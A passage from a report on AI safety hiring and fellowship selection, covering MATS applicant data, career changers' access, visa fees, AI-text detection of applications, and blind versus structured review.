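Prestige had a much larger effect in the economics admissions data. Bai and colleagues found that graduates of the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago were twice as likely as other applicants to get into a top-ten PhD programme, and much more likely to become assistant professors at a top-ten department. A degree from one of these universities mattered more than either the referees' score or the exam score.

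This doesn't necessarily mean admissions committees were unfair. The universities had already selected these students from a large pool, so the committees may have used the degree as a sign of ability that the other scores missed. Or committees at every stage may have liked the same names. The consulting study measured work directly and found a small effect, while the economics study measured who got prestigious jobs and found a large one. Critics would expect that pattern if prestige affects careers more than it affects work, but the studies cover such different people and tasks that it isn't strong evidence.

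A publication record is a credential more closely tied to research. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* used application data to predict which fellows later published. Given a random pair of fellows, one who later published and one who didn't, the models ranked the one who published higher 72–78% of the time. In the two most recent cohorts studied, reviewers' scores for past publications contributed most to the predictions.

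These results are also probably too high, since MATS again tested the models on the people it had used to build them. Only 13 of the 87 fellows in the most recent cohort had published, because they had been given about six months to do so. Past publications may predict later ones partly because some fellows already had co-authors and unfinished papers when they arrived.

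## How newcomers and career changers without contacts fare

Supporters and critics of vouching disagree about whether it shuts out capable people who have no contacts in the field. Nobody has followed a group of rejected applicants to find out how capable they were, so most of the evidence comes from interviews and personal accounts. These describe the obstacles well but can't show how many capable people give up.

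### Professionals from other fields

*AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, a 2026 study by a small team of career changers, examined why AI safety organisations struggle to hire generalists. The team contacted about 20 organisations, held seven interviews and received one written reply. Four participants said they hired mostly through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it.

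The team then interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. Thirteen professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and operations, described the move as the most complicated career change they had made.

Most of the professionals responded to a request in the first article for stories about moving into AI safety. People who had struggled probably had more reason to respond, and the team didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking.

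One interviewee went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. Five of the seven people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested whether a candidate had attended the right events, joined the right programmes and learned the vocabulary. Seven professionals eventually could no longer justify the effort.

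Employers can also misread experience from other sectors. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, wrote that several people had called former government staff too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI safety. The worker's job had required constantly making decisions with little information and few resources.

Hiring managers had difficulties too. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job. Another found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. That result supports employers who distrust CVs, and also suggests that screening by CV can eliminate the best candidate.

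Some rejected candidates are good. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. A commenter on *A plea to the laid-off from an ex-Googler* said their organisation had recently turned down exceptionally talented and persistent people.

If 20 equally qualified people compete for each job, someone who applies for ten of these jobs has about a 60% chance of getting no offer. That is hard on the candidate, but each employer still hires someone good. The field loses when the rejected person gives up, or when an employer passes over a better candidate for someone it knows.

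### Working unpaid to become known

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes spending six months trying to get paid work in the field. During that time, Marais redesigned an events page for one AI safety organisation and a whole website for another, both as a volunteer. Career advisers and people at a conference said the field needed these skills. By June 2026, Marais had some promising leads but no contract.

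Advisers had repeatedly told Marais to write in public. Public writing shows commitment and clear thinking but isn't an obvious way to assess a designer. Ben West, who hires generalists, shared these doubts in the comments and advised people to demonstrate success in the kind of work they want to do.

West also found it hard to advertise for highly skilled generalists. Putting "senior" in the title discourages talented young people, and asking for people who have done the same job before excludes too many others. Asking people whose standards he trusts for referrals works well, but it "means I don't hire from outside my circle".

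Unpaid work is also easier for people with savings or a partner's income. Another commenter on Marais's post wondered whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Three of the 18 professionals in the interview study had received grants or paid fellowships to help them change careers.

People can enter AI safety without a technical background or existing contacts. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by a former school principal who found a full-time AI safety job after about a year. The writer did so partly by making contacts, including the director of an AI safety organisation, whom they coached weekly.

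### Why generalists depend more on contacts

A newcomer to research can start with a programme that doesn't require references. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports getting a place on SPAR after about nine hours of applications and interviews. yeedrag's referees for other programmes were a manager at an insurance company and a professor who had supervised research outside AI safety. After a successful project at SPAR, a newcomer could have a referee in AI safety.

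Generalists have far fewer fellowships open to them than researchers do. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (Clay, August 2025) counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research. Each of the three accepted at most 2% of applicants. By April 2026, two organisations launching a residency for generalists counted about seven non-research programmes, which together took around 300 fellows a year, still a small fraction of the number in research fellowships.

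An unknown researcher can get a calibrated reference from a fellowship mentor, but an experienced operations manager usually has to find a reference elsewhere.

Clay argues that selecting fellows for research ability also puts the wrong people in non-research jobs. Someone better than 94% of people at research may not get into a fellowship, even if they are better than 99% at policy work or advocacy. Many people who now run organisations or work on policy were first selected as researchers, so they may be doing what they are second best at.

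Clay compares two applicants for a senior management job. One completed MATS, became a researcher and was later promoted to manage other researchers. The other has an MBA and managed people at a technology company before discovering AI safety. Clay thinks many employers would see the first as more committed to the mission, even if the second had spent a lot of their free time on AI safety.

A hiring manager replied that they would choose the former researcher, but for a different reason. They said they could train a researcher to manage people adequately, and had done so, but couldn't give the other applicant enough technical understanding to set priorities. They also said their bar for commitment was low and that they had hired at least four people who looked less committed to EA than either applicant.

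This is a good reason to prefer researchers for jobs that involve choosing between research projects, but less so for jobs in finance or events. The hiring manager also thought they might have missed two or three of those four hires if the CV reviewer hadn't recognised what made them stand out. Applicants from well-known programmes such as MATS avoid this problem because reviewers know what success there looks like.

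In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek similarly writes that organisations can usually hire outsiders for finance and legal work but want people who know the field to manage programmes or find talent. Zurek got into this kind of work through Astra, which provided a mentor, connections and six months of full-time training. Zurek couldn't imagine entering from outside without something similar.

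Zurek had been around AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on posts from a few organisations, including MATS. Zurek also claimed in the review that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders (people who recruit and organise others) outside the community. A commenter disagreed, pointing to the environmental, labour and religious movements, which have organised people for decades. Zurek answered that such people exist but are hard to find because employers have no obvious group to approach. Employers who search mainly through their own contacts are especially unlikely to find them.

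### Context and fit in senior hiring

Employers often say that experienced people are rejected for lacking "context". According to gergo (2025, *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*), context includes knowing what the main organisations do, which risks worry them, and the meaning of terms such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. One professional couldn't understand why Open Philanthropy had turned them down in the first round for a chief of staff job. After attending an EA conference, they told gergo that they now understood.

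Many senior jobs are never publicly advertised. gergo guessed that organisations filled 30–50% of paid jobs without an ordinary open hiring round. A commenter, Conor Barnes, put the share at over 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. These are only impressions, but if Barnes is right, contacts would matter more for senior jobs, because an outsider relying on advertisements can compete for about four in five junior jobs but fewer than one in five senior ones.

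In July 2026, a recruiter counted 27 searches for senior operations staff, of which only seven had produced a hire in the previous six months. About half of those hires came through closed rounds. Employers filled some of the other posts in the following month.

The recruiter first assumed that suitable people were rare, but changed their mind after talking to about 100 people, around 40% of whom had more than ten years' experience. Many had taken several AI safety courses and seemed committed to the mission. Employers tended to reject them either at the first stage or at the very end, often for poor cultural fit, and some had been rejected at both stages.

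A fieldbuilder replied that rejecting people early for poor fit saves everyone time, and that moving between early and late rejections was a red flag. Organisations also need staff who understand the strategy if they want to promote them later. Some hiring managers had been open to senior outsiders and became wary only after bad experiences. The fieldbuilder conceded that so many searches ending without a hire suggested a serious need for more talent.

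The argument that repeated rejections are a red flag is weak when competition is strong, because even excellent candidates are usually rejected many times. But competition can't explain why employers left some posts unfilled rather than hire any of the applicants. The applicants may have lacked something important, or the employers may have misjudged them. Another commenter thought that young founders sometimes reject senior people for "culture fit" because the founders aren't ready to give anyone else real authority.

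Employers' bad experiences are relevant evidence, but nobody has published how many senior outsiders these employers hired or how many of those hires did well. gergo also thinks hiring managers expect older people to be harder to persuade. An employer who acts on that belief judges individuals by a supposed average for their age, which is another case of statistical discrimination. One older commenter said they had often encountered ageism in EA, while another, who had just turned 50, said they had found people receptive.

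A newcomer's chances depend heavily on how quickly they can learn the context. Several employers in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* said a competent senior professional can learn it in only weeks. One had hired someone senior with no AI safety experience who learned fast and made the organisation much more efficient. A commenter who had run an AI safety group doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring.

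David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager who commented on gergo's post, didn't mind if candidates had never heard phrases such as "takeoff speed", but he wanted them to take the risk seriously and understand the idea of very fast AI development. An interviewer can check this by asking a candidate to think through a scenario in ordinary words.

Employers could also hire experienced outsiders for short projects. One commenter connects lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience to organisations working on policy. Either side can leave at the end of a project if the arrangement goes badly, which avoids much of the risk that makes employers cautious. Operations and communications work should be easier to divide into short projects than research.

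### Applying again

In summer 2026, 569 MATS applicants, about a quarter of the total, said they had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares them with first-time applicants, after removing duplicates.

| | Returning applicants | First-time applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of applicants | 567 | 1,633 |
| Ranked, all tracks | 86 (15.2%) | 102 (6.2%) |
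| Reached the last stage, empirical track | 278 | 513 |
| Ranked, of those | 72 (25.9%) | 75 (14.6%) |

In MATS's empirical track, returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to reach the last stage and, once there, about 1.8 times as likely to be on a mentor's list. This seems to contradict MATS's conclusion that returning applicants gain most of their advantage in the early stages and that mentors don't see the two groups very differently. The groups' average rubric scores at the last stage were almost the same (2.51 for returning applicants and 2.44 for first-timers), so mentors were probably responding to something the rubric didn't measure. It could have been better research ideas, a better choice of mentors, or a new referee in the field.

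None of this proves that people improve between applications, because stronger applicants may be more likely to reapply. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 150 have a 25% chance of making a mentor's list each time and 850 have a 3% chance. About 6.3% will succeed. If 60% of the stronger applicants who fail try again, compared with 10% of the weaker ones, about 13% of those who reapply will succeed. That is about twice the original rate, even though nobody has improved.

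MATS recommends recording which cohort a returning applicant previously applied to and how far they got. That would help, but simply comparing each person's two scores could still mislead, because someone who failed with an unluckily low score will tend to score higher next time even without having learned anything.

BlueDot presents a similar puzzle. According to gergo, it often turns down promising people who write poor applications. Many get in on their third attempt, and gergo isn't sure whether they have learned more about the field or just put more effort into the form. Reapplying to MATS looks worthwhile for people who came close or have done substantial work since. The average success rate of returning applicants is a poor guide to the chances of someone whom MATS rejected early and who has nothing new to show.

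### Whom newcomers compete with

Applicants without advanced degrees faced more competition from applicants with doctorates over four successive MATS cohorts. The figures in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* cover everyone who completed an application, including those MATS rejected.

| Cohort | Applications | Doctorate | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
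| 6.0 | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

From cohort 6.0 to cohort 9.0, the number of applicants with doctorates rose from about 240 to about 360.

The summer 2026 row can't show whether the trend reversed, because a quarter of applicants are missing from it. The true doctorate share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of them had doctorates, to 33%, the highest of any cohort, if all of them did. The Bachelor's share could also be much higher than 35%. A change in how MATS recorded degrees might explain the missing data.

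### Helping people who came close

Programmes learn a lot about the applicants they almost accept but usually discard that information. One workshop's organisers admit in *Lateral workshop applications* that they turned away top candidates for lack of room and surely misread a handful of others.

Zurek suggests telling such people that they met the standard and letting them go straight to the interview stage of a similar programme. Programmes could also exchange the applications of strong candidates they couldn't take, since many forms already ask permission to share data. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes giving promising rejected candidates a reference. This could especially help outsiders, because a fellowship's selectors have seen their work and employers know the fellowship's standards.

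An applicant who collected rejection letters from about 20 organisations found that almost all told people to reapply and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which applicants to advanced fellowships have probably already heard of. A few offered almost no feedback or resources. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, had seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicants, including people who were overqualified or had applied to the wrong track. Horizon invited its strongest rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and added them to lists of recommended candidates.

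*AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* recommends that every programme have at least two rejection letters, one for near misses and one for people who need much more preparation. An applicant also proposed a shared database that would record which kind of rejection each person had received. The distinction is useful in a private letter but riskier in a database. A "near miss" label could help someone get hired elsewhere, but a "long shot" label could spread one programme's mistake to every other employer. Sharing only positive judgements would avoid most of that risk.

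There are few results so far. The recruiter who counted unfilled operations jobs had sent employers about 60 referrals, and several hiring managers found them useful. Few had led to offers, but the earliest were only two weeks old. Nobody has published evidence that better rejection letters lead to more successful applications or keep people in the field. A programme could test whether referrals help by asking applicants it narrowly rejected for permission to recommend them to other employers, recommending a random half of those who agree, and counting how many in each half have found AI safety work a year later.

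## How candidates from outside the English-speaking countries fare

A career changer in Nairobi or São Paulo may lack contacts in AI safety, just as one in London may. They may also live far from the field's hubs, need a visa, have to write and interview in a second language, or have referees whom employers don't know. These barriers affect different groups. An Australian may need a visa but no help with English, while a German who studied in London may have a well-known referee and still write applications in a second language.

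### What nationality figures can show

MATS accepts applicants of all nationalities and says roughly half of its fellows are international. That would be about 60 people in a cohort of 120. There seem to be no comparable public figures for people in AI safety jobs.

MATS doesn't define "international". The term would presumably cover both a Canadian who studied in Toronto and a Brazilian who has never lived outside Brazil, though only the Brazilian is likely to be working in a second language. It would presumably also cover an Indian citizen who went to Stanford at 18 and has American professors as referees, but not a US citizen who grew up speaking Spanish.

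As with Anthropic's figure for staff with PhDs, we can't tell from the share alone whether international applicants are as likely to get in as others. Suppose half of the 126 offers for summer 2026 went to international applicants. If they made up 70% of the 2,203 people who applied, about 4% of them got an offer, compared with almost 10% of domestic applicants. If they made up only 40%, about 7% of them got an offer, compared with about 5% of domestic applicants.

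MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares applicants by gender and race, but not by nationality, country of residence or first language. Race is a poor substitute, since it puts a Chinese American from Boston in the same group as an applicant from Chengdu. MATS could separate the barriers of location, credentials and language by asking applicants where they live, where they took their last degree and which language they went to school in.

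### Distance from the Bay Area and London

Anyone who lives far from the San Francisco Bay Area or London, including people in Ohio or Scotland, has fewer chances to meet future colleagues and often has to move to take a job.

A residential fellowship can help candidates from outside the English-speaking countries build a network. MATS fellows share an office, meals and housing during the 12-week main phase, and MATS lists future collaborators and a social network among the benefits. Zurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that Astra brought them to the Bay Area.

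Some MATS streams are remote. A fellow who stays at home can still get a reference from a mentor, but misses shared meals and the chance to meet people working nearby. Zurek suspects that fewer than the commonly quoted 80% of people who finish short or remote programmes stay in AI safety. If so, distance may not be the cause, because people who can't move for a fellowship may also be unable to move for a job. MATS could learn more by comparing the later careers of remote and in-person fellows who received similar mentor evaluations.

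Some kinds of work have hubs outside the Bay Area and London. According to Zurek, people working on US policy will probably have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and those working on EU policy will probably need to be in Brussels.

Distance can also matter during selection. METR's in-person trial is easy to attend from San Francisco, but someone in Jakarta could have to take a long flight and apply for a visa.

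### Visas and citizenship

Visa rules affect candidates who have no right to work in the job's country, however good their English or references. The H-1B is a common US visa for skilled staff, and an employer must file a petition for a particular worker. US law caps the number of new H-1B workers each year but exempts universities and some non-profit research organisations.

A presidential proclamation in September 2025 made this route much more expensive. According to the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), new H-1B petitions had to come with a $100,000 payment. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the payment generally didn't apply to people already in the country who were extending their stay or changing their visa status. An employer could therefore usually avoid it by hiring an international student finishing a degree at Berkeley,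 but not by hiring an equally good engineer living in Bangalore.

On 8 June 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the policy that implemented the $100,000 H-1B visa fee, and in July an appeals court order barred the government from collecting it. The president has since extended the fee proclamation into 2027, but Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* reports that the court order still blocks the fee. The administration has also introduced other restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners, according to *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026), a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

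The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a separate fee. Its draft rule from August, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), would add $103,265 to the existing fees for every petition that counts towards the annual cap, including petitions for people with advanced degrees from US universities.

| | Proclamation of September 2025 | Proposed rule of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100,000 | $103,265 |
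| New worker living abroad | Covered | Covered if the cap applies |
| Student in the US changing to an H-1B | Usually not covered | Covered if the cap applies |
| Employer exempt from the cap | Covered | Not covered |
| Position in September 2026 | Extended, but a court order bars collection | Proposed |

An H-1B normally lasts up to three years at first, so the proposed fee would come to about $34,000 a year. A frontier AI company could easily pay that for a researcher it wanted. A small non-profit might have to take part of it from another salary, unless it was exempt from the cap. Employers also have to decide whom to interview before they know which fee, if any, they will owe, and that uncertainty alone may deter some of them.

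Getting into a fellowship doesn't remove the visa barriers to a later job. Someone could do MATS remotely, impress their mentor and then find that US employers won't sponsor their visa. A job in London is subject to British immigration rules instead of American ones. Visa sponsorship doesn't make someone eligible for government posts that require citizenship or a security clearance.

Visa rules show who faces this barrier, but there are no public counts of AI safety candidates who lost an offer because of a visa. An employer could collect such counts by recording each candidate it rejected for this reason and at what stage.

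### Machine-detected text in MATS applications

Second-language writers can now get help with their English from AI tools, but this may count against them if selectors distrust text that looks machine-written. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS checked applicants' written answers with Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector that scored each answer from 0 (human) to 1 (AI-generated).

MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one answer with an AI-detection score of 0.9 or more.

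| Kind of text | Texts checked | Scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Writing samples | 685 | 9% |
| Explanation of top three choices | 1,977 | 22% |
| Answers for the empirical track | 1,588 | 35% |
| Answers for policy and strategy | 407 | 43% |
| Answers for technical governance | 347 | 51% |

Applicants seem to have used AI much more for their answers on the application form than for their writing samples, some of which they had probably written before applying.

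Mentors' teams ranked 5.1% of the 430 applicants whose explanation of their top three choices had a high AI score, compared with 9.7% of the 1,546 who scored zero. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the scores only weakly predicted individual outcomes. Given one applicant a team had ranked and one it hadn't, guessing from the scores which was ranked would be right about 57% of the time, or 55% among empirical applicants who reached the last stage.

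MATS can't tell whether selectors marked people down for using AI or the flagged answers were worse. Human readers' dislike of AI prose probably explains little of the early gap, because a language model scored the materials at that stage. The formula for the empirical track's overall score doesn't include Pangram's results either. People who leave the writing to an AI tool may also put less thought into their answers or care less about getting in.

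MATS has no data on applicants' first language, so the gap between applicants Pangram flagged and those it didn't isn't evidence of a gap between native English speakers and everyone else. That gap would hurt second-language applicants as a group only if Pangram flagged them more often, either because it misclassified their own writing as AI text or because more of them used AI.

### False alarms on second-language writing

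The concern that detectors mistake second-language writing for AI text comes largely from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which also appears in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The study tested seven widely used detectors on a set of essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of them as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

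Some detectors of this kind rely on perplexity, which measures how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. People with a limited vocabulary tend to use predictable words, as language models do. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though AI had now edited them.

Newer research shows that the problem depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers, each in its original form and as corrected by a professional editor. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. On documents written before ChatGPT, the false alarm rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%.

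Improving the English didn't consistently reduce false alarms from AI-text detectors. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-alarm rate from 25% to 32% but lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native speakers and didn't test Pangram, so their results can't show whether MATS's checks were biased.

*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech used less predictable words, on average, than essays by native speakers, which is the reverse of the pattern in English.

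Pangram does much better than the detectors in the 2023 study. The company reports a false-alarm rate of 0.032% on second-language English, compared with 0.01% in general. On second-language texts of at least 300 words, it reports a rate of 0.02% for Pangram and 1.4% for Turnitin, a rival. The company has an interest in such comparisons, but outside tests also find few false alarms. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts. In a test by Epoch AI, a research group, it flagged none of 495 human passages, though the passages were by well-known writers, who aren't much like second-language applicants.

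The closest comparison with MATS comes from university admissions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. The researchers assumed that applicants didn't use AI before ChatGPT's release, so they counted any earlier essay flagged as AI-written as a false alarm. Pangram wrongly flagged about 0.3% of these earlier applicants, and another detector, GPTZero, about 0.8%. The researchers found no evidence that false alarms were more common for international applicants or for people who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores.

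Most of their essays were 250 to 500 words, and some application answers are shorter. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. Pangram's comparison with Turnitin excludes texts that short.

Even so, false alarms are unlikely to explain most of MATS's results. The fields in the table contain 5,004 texts, of which Pangram flagged about 1,400. If people had written all 5,004 without help, a false-alarm rate of 0.032% would produce about two flags, and even Turnitin's 1.4% would produce only about 70. Fast-DetectGPT's 25% would produce more than 1,200, so a programme using a different detector could wrongly flag many people.

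MATS could check this by running Pangram on applications from before ChatGPT's release and comparing the results by country and first language. It has run since late 2021, so it may still have such applications, though its early cohorts may be too small to reveal a modest difference.

### Asking an AI tool to polish the English

Pangram flags many human-written texts that an AI tool has polished. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–15, but it flagged 64% of the polished versions. For abstracts from 2023–25, it flagged 80% of the polished versions.

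The model was told to rewrite the text at least a little, so its edits may have gone beyond correcting grammar. Karr and colleagues didn't study multilingual writers as a group, but their results suggest that an applicant who thinks through an answer alone and then asks ChatGPT to fix the English could easily be among MATS's 772.

People who try to hide their use of AI are much more likely to avoid detection. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI-edited and AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a tool designed to evade detectors, Pangram and GPTZero each flagged fewer than 4%. Epoch AI found that Pangram missed 10% of passages in which a model imitated a particular author, and 25% of those in a scientific style. A penalty based on detection will therefore often fall on applicants who openly use AI to polish their English and miss those who disguise fully generated answers.

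This matters for candidates from abroad if they use AI more, as they did in the admissions data. In 2025, 69.3% of international applicants to the policy programme submitted at least one essay that GPTZero identified as AI-written, compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants. Weak English doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because AI use was about the same at all levels of the verbal entrance exam, and the gap between international and domestic applicants was larger than the gap between people who did and didn't submit language-test scores.

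With AI's help, the grammar, style and clarity of applicants' essays improved sharply after ChatGPT's release, and by 2025 the gains for international applicants were roughly double those for domestic ones. The evidence that the essays' content improved was less clear.

Applicants who used AI to write essays were less likely to be admitted. Isley and colleagues compared applicants who were similar on about 400 measures, including grades, work experience and recommendation letters. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, each AI-written essay was associated with a probability of admission 1.5 percentage points lower. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.32 such essays on average, for a total difference of about 3.5 points. The estimate doesn't adjust for essay quality, so it includes any benefit from better writing. Unmeasured differences between applicants could still explain some of the gap.

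Isley and colleagues asked five admissions staff to judge, without a detector, whether up to 100 essays each were written by AI. Their ratings would correctly identify the AI essay in a pair of one human and one AI essay about 70% of the time. The staff also gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers accounted for the essays' quality. If MATS stopped using Pangram, its mentors might still mark down writing they suspected was AI-written.

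A uniform penalty for AI use would lower international applicants' scores more on average, because more of them used AI. At the 2025 rates of use, if everyone who used AI lost 3.5 points, international applicants would lose about 2.4 points on average and domestic applicants about 1.3. This is a penalty for using AI, not for speaking English as a second language. The programme had banned AI, so the penalty may be smaller where applicants are free to use it.

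MATS wants to keep using Pangram but is considering a more explicit policy, which it thinks might be fairer and discourage AI use. The right policy depends on the job. An employer hiring someone to write policy briefs in English has good reason to test unaided writing. An employer hiring an interpretability researcher mostly needs to know whether the ideas are the applicant's own, so it could allow help with language and ask about the ideas in an interview.

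Interviews and timed tests are difficult for second-language speakers because they can't take an extra hour to find the right words. In the short reasoning tests that MATS and GovAI use, someone who reads English slowly might run out of time on problems they could solve. An employer could test this by giving a random half of applicants ten more minutes and checking whether second-language speakers gain more from it than native speakers do.

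### Referees whom employers don't know

Many candidates outside the English-speaking countries have studied and worked only with people unknown to AI safety employers, so their references count for less. The same is true for many graduates of little-known American colleges.

The 2022 essay *EA is too reliant on personal connections* argues that this reliance adds to the movement's lack of linguistic and geographic diversity. It links to other essays about those problems but gives no evidence on how much personal connections contribute to them. MATS's records can't show this either, because MATS sorts referees by type of workplace and not by country.

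Employers can ask for references without requiring familiar names. A commenter on the essay praised the form used by the grantmaker EA Funds as a "good middle-ground", because having a referee the fund managers know helps but isn't required. The commenter added that practice can differ from policy.

The public policy programme in the admissions study also has each referee fill in a cover sheet about their relationship to the applicant, how many other letters they are writing and whom they are comparing the applicant with. This makes an unfamiliar referee's praise easier to interpret. An employer with this information still won't know how generous the referee is, but "the best of the 40 students I have supervised" is more informative than "brilliant".

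Training programmes in Africa, Latin America and Asia could go further by giving employers repeated experience of the same mentors' recommendations. In the earlier worked example, an employer that knew nothing about a referee's generosity gave a candidate of quality 2 an expected estimate of 0.84. If the employer hired several people on that referee's recommendation and saw how they did, the variance in its estimate of the referee's generosity might fall from 4 to 0.5. The next candidate of quality 2 would then get an expected estimate of 1.2, which is the bar for an offer.

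This would work only if employers took a chance on the programme's early graduates, who would gain least from their mentors' praise. A programme could make that easier by pairing each local mentor with a remote one whom employers already know. The two could assess the same fellows separately, and employers could compare their assessments to learn how to interpret the local mentor's.

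## Blind and structured review as remedies

Employers who want names and contacts to matter less have two main remedies, blind review and structured review. Blind review hides identifying details, such as an applicant's name, university or employer, from the people judging the application. Structured review means judging all applicants on the same questions or tasks, against criteria the employer set beforehand. An employer can use either without the other. For example, a panel can ask everyone the same questions while knowing who they are, and a reviewer can read anonymous CVs with no set criteria.

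### What an employer can hide

Written tests are the easiest part of an application to make anonymous. A coordinator replaces each name with a number, and the marker still has everything needed to judge the answers.

CVs are harder to anonymise because the details that identify people are often the ones reviewers want to judge. *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of trials published by the German labour-economics institute IZA, points out that maternity leave reveals a candidate's gender and that fluency in a foreign language can suggest where they come from. In a German trial, a standard application form with no personal details worked well. Blacking out details on finished CVs took a lot of time and led to mistakes.

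A publication list makes anonymity almost impossible, since a reviewer can search for any title and find its authors. Removing the names from a paper doesn't always hide who wrote it either. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) cites software that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for people with at least 100 earlier publications.

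AI safety is a small enough field that an experienced reviewer may recognise a candidate's project from one sentence about it. Blind review therefore hides newcomers more reliably than insiders, and reviewers may still be able to favour people they know. Interviews and references reveal who the candidate is, so hiding names mostly affects the early stages of hiring.

### Prestige in scientific peer review

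Most trials of anonymous job applications hid gender or ethnic origin, not where people had studied. The best evidence on prestige comes from scientific conferences and journals, where "single-blind" reviewers can see the authors' names and "double-blind" reviewers can't.

In an experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, Tomkins and colleagues assigned each of 500 papers to two single-blind and two double-blind reviewers. They estimated how much more likely single-blind reviewers were to favour papers by prestigious authors, after allowing for the scores that double-blind reviewers gave the same papers.

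The odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for those from a top-50 university, and 2.10 times as high for those from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook. A paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a positive review would have a 41% chance if it had a famous author, 40% if it came from a top-50 university, and 47% if it came from one of those companies.

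Some of the gap may reflect real quality. Two double-blind reviewers of the same paper often disagreed (their scores correlated at only 0.38), so their average is a noisy measure of its quality. If papers from the four companies were better, part of that difference would therefore look like favouritism. But a rough calculation suggests they would have had to be nearly a standard deviation better than other papers to explain the whole company effect.

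Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to read, and those who could see authors' names were more likely to bid for papers from top universities and companies. The two groups of reviewers may therefore have differed in more than whether they could see names.

According to Tomkins and colleagues, Okike and colleagues ruled out differences in quality by having every reviewer assess the same invented paper. The paper listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors, and an orthopaedics journal sent it to 256 reviewers. Of the 119 who completed a review, those who could see the names were significantly more favourable.

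The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, switched to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021), an analysis of 5,027 submissions, reports that the most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly after the change. Papers rejected when reviewers could see authors' names also received more citations than papers rejected after the change, which suggests that double-blind reviewers were better at spotting weak papers. But the analysis compares different years, and other things about the conference may also have changed.

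Blind review doesn't always help people outside the top institutions. In an earlier trial at the *American Economic Review*, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. As Tomkins and colleagues summarise her results, authors from mid-ranking institutions, foreign authors and authors outside academia did better when reviewers knew who they were. There was no significant difference for authors from the top or bottom institutions.

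These reviewers all had a complete paper to judge. Someone screening CVs has much less evidence, so hiding the university and employer removes a larger share of it. An AI safety employer could make up for this by asking every applicant for a short piece of work at the same stage.

### Trials of anonymous job applications

Trials in France, Sweden and Australia hid applicants' personal details but left their education and work history visible. They therefore provide evidence about bias based on gender and origin, but little evidence about bias based on prestige.

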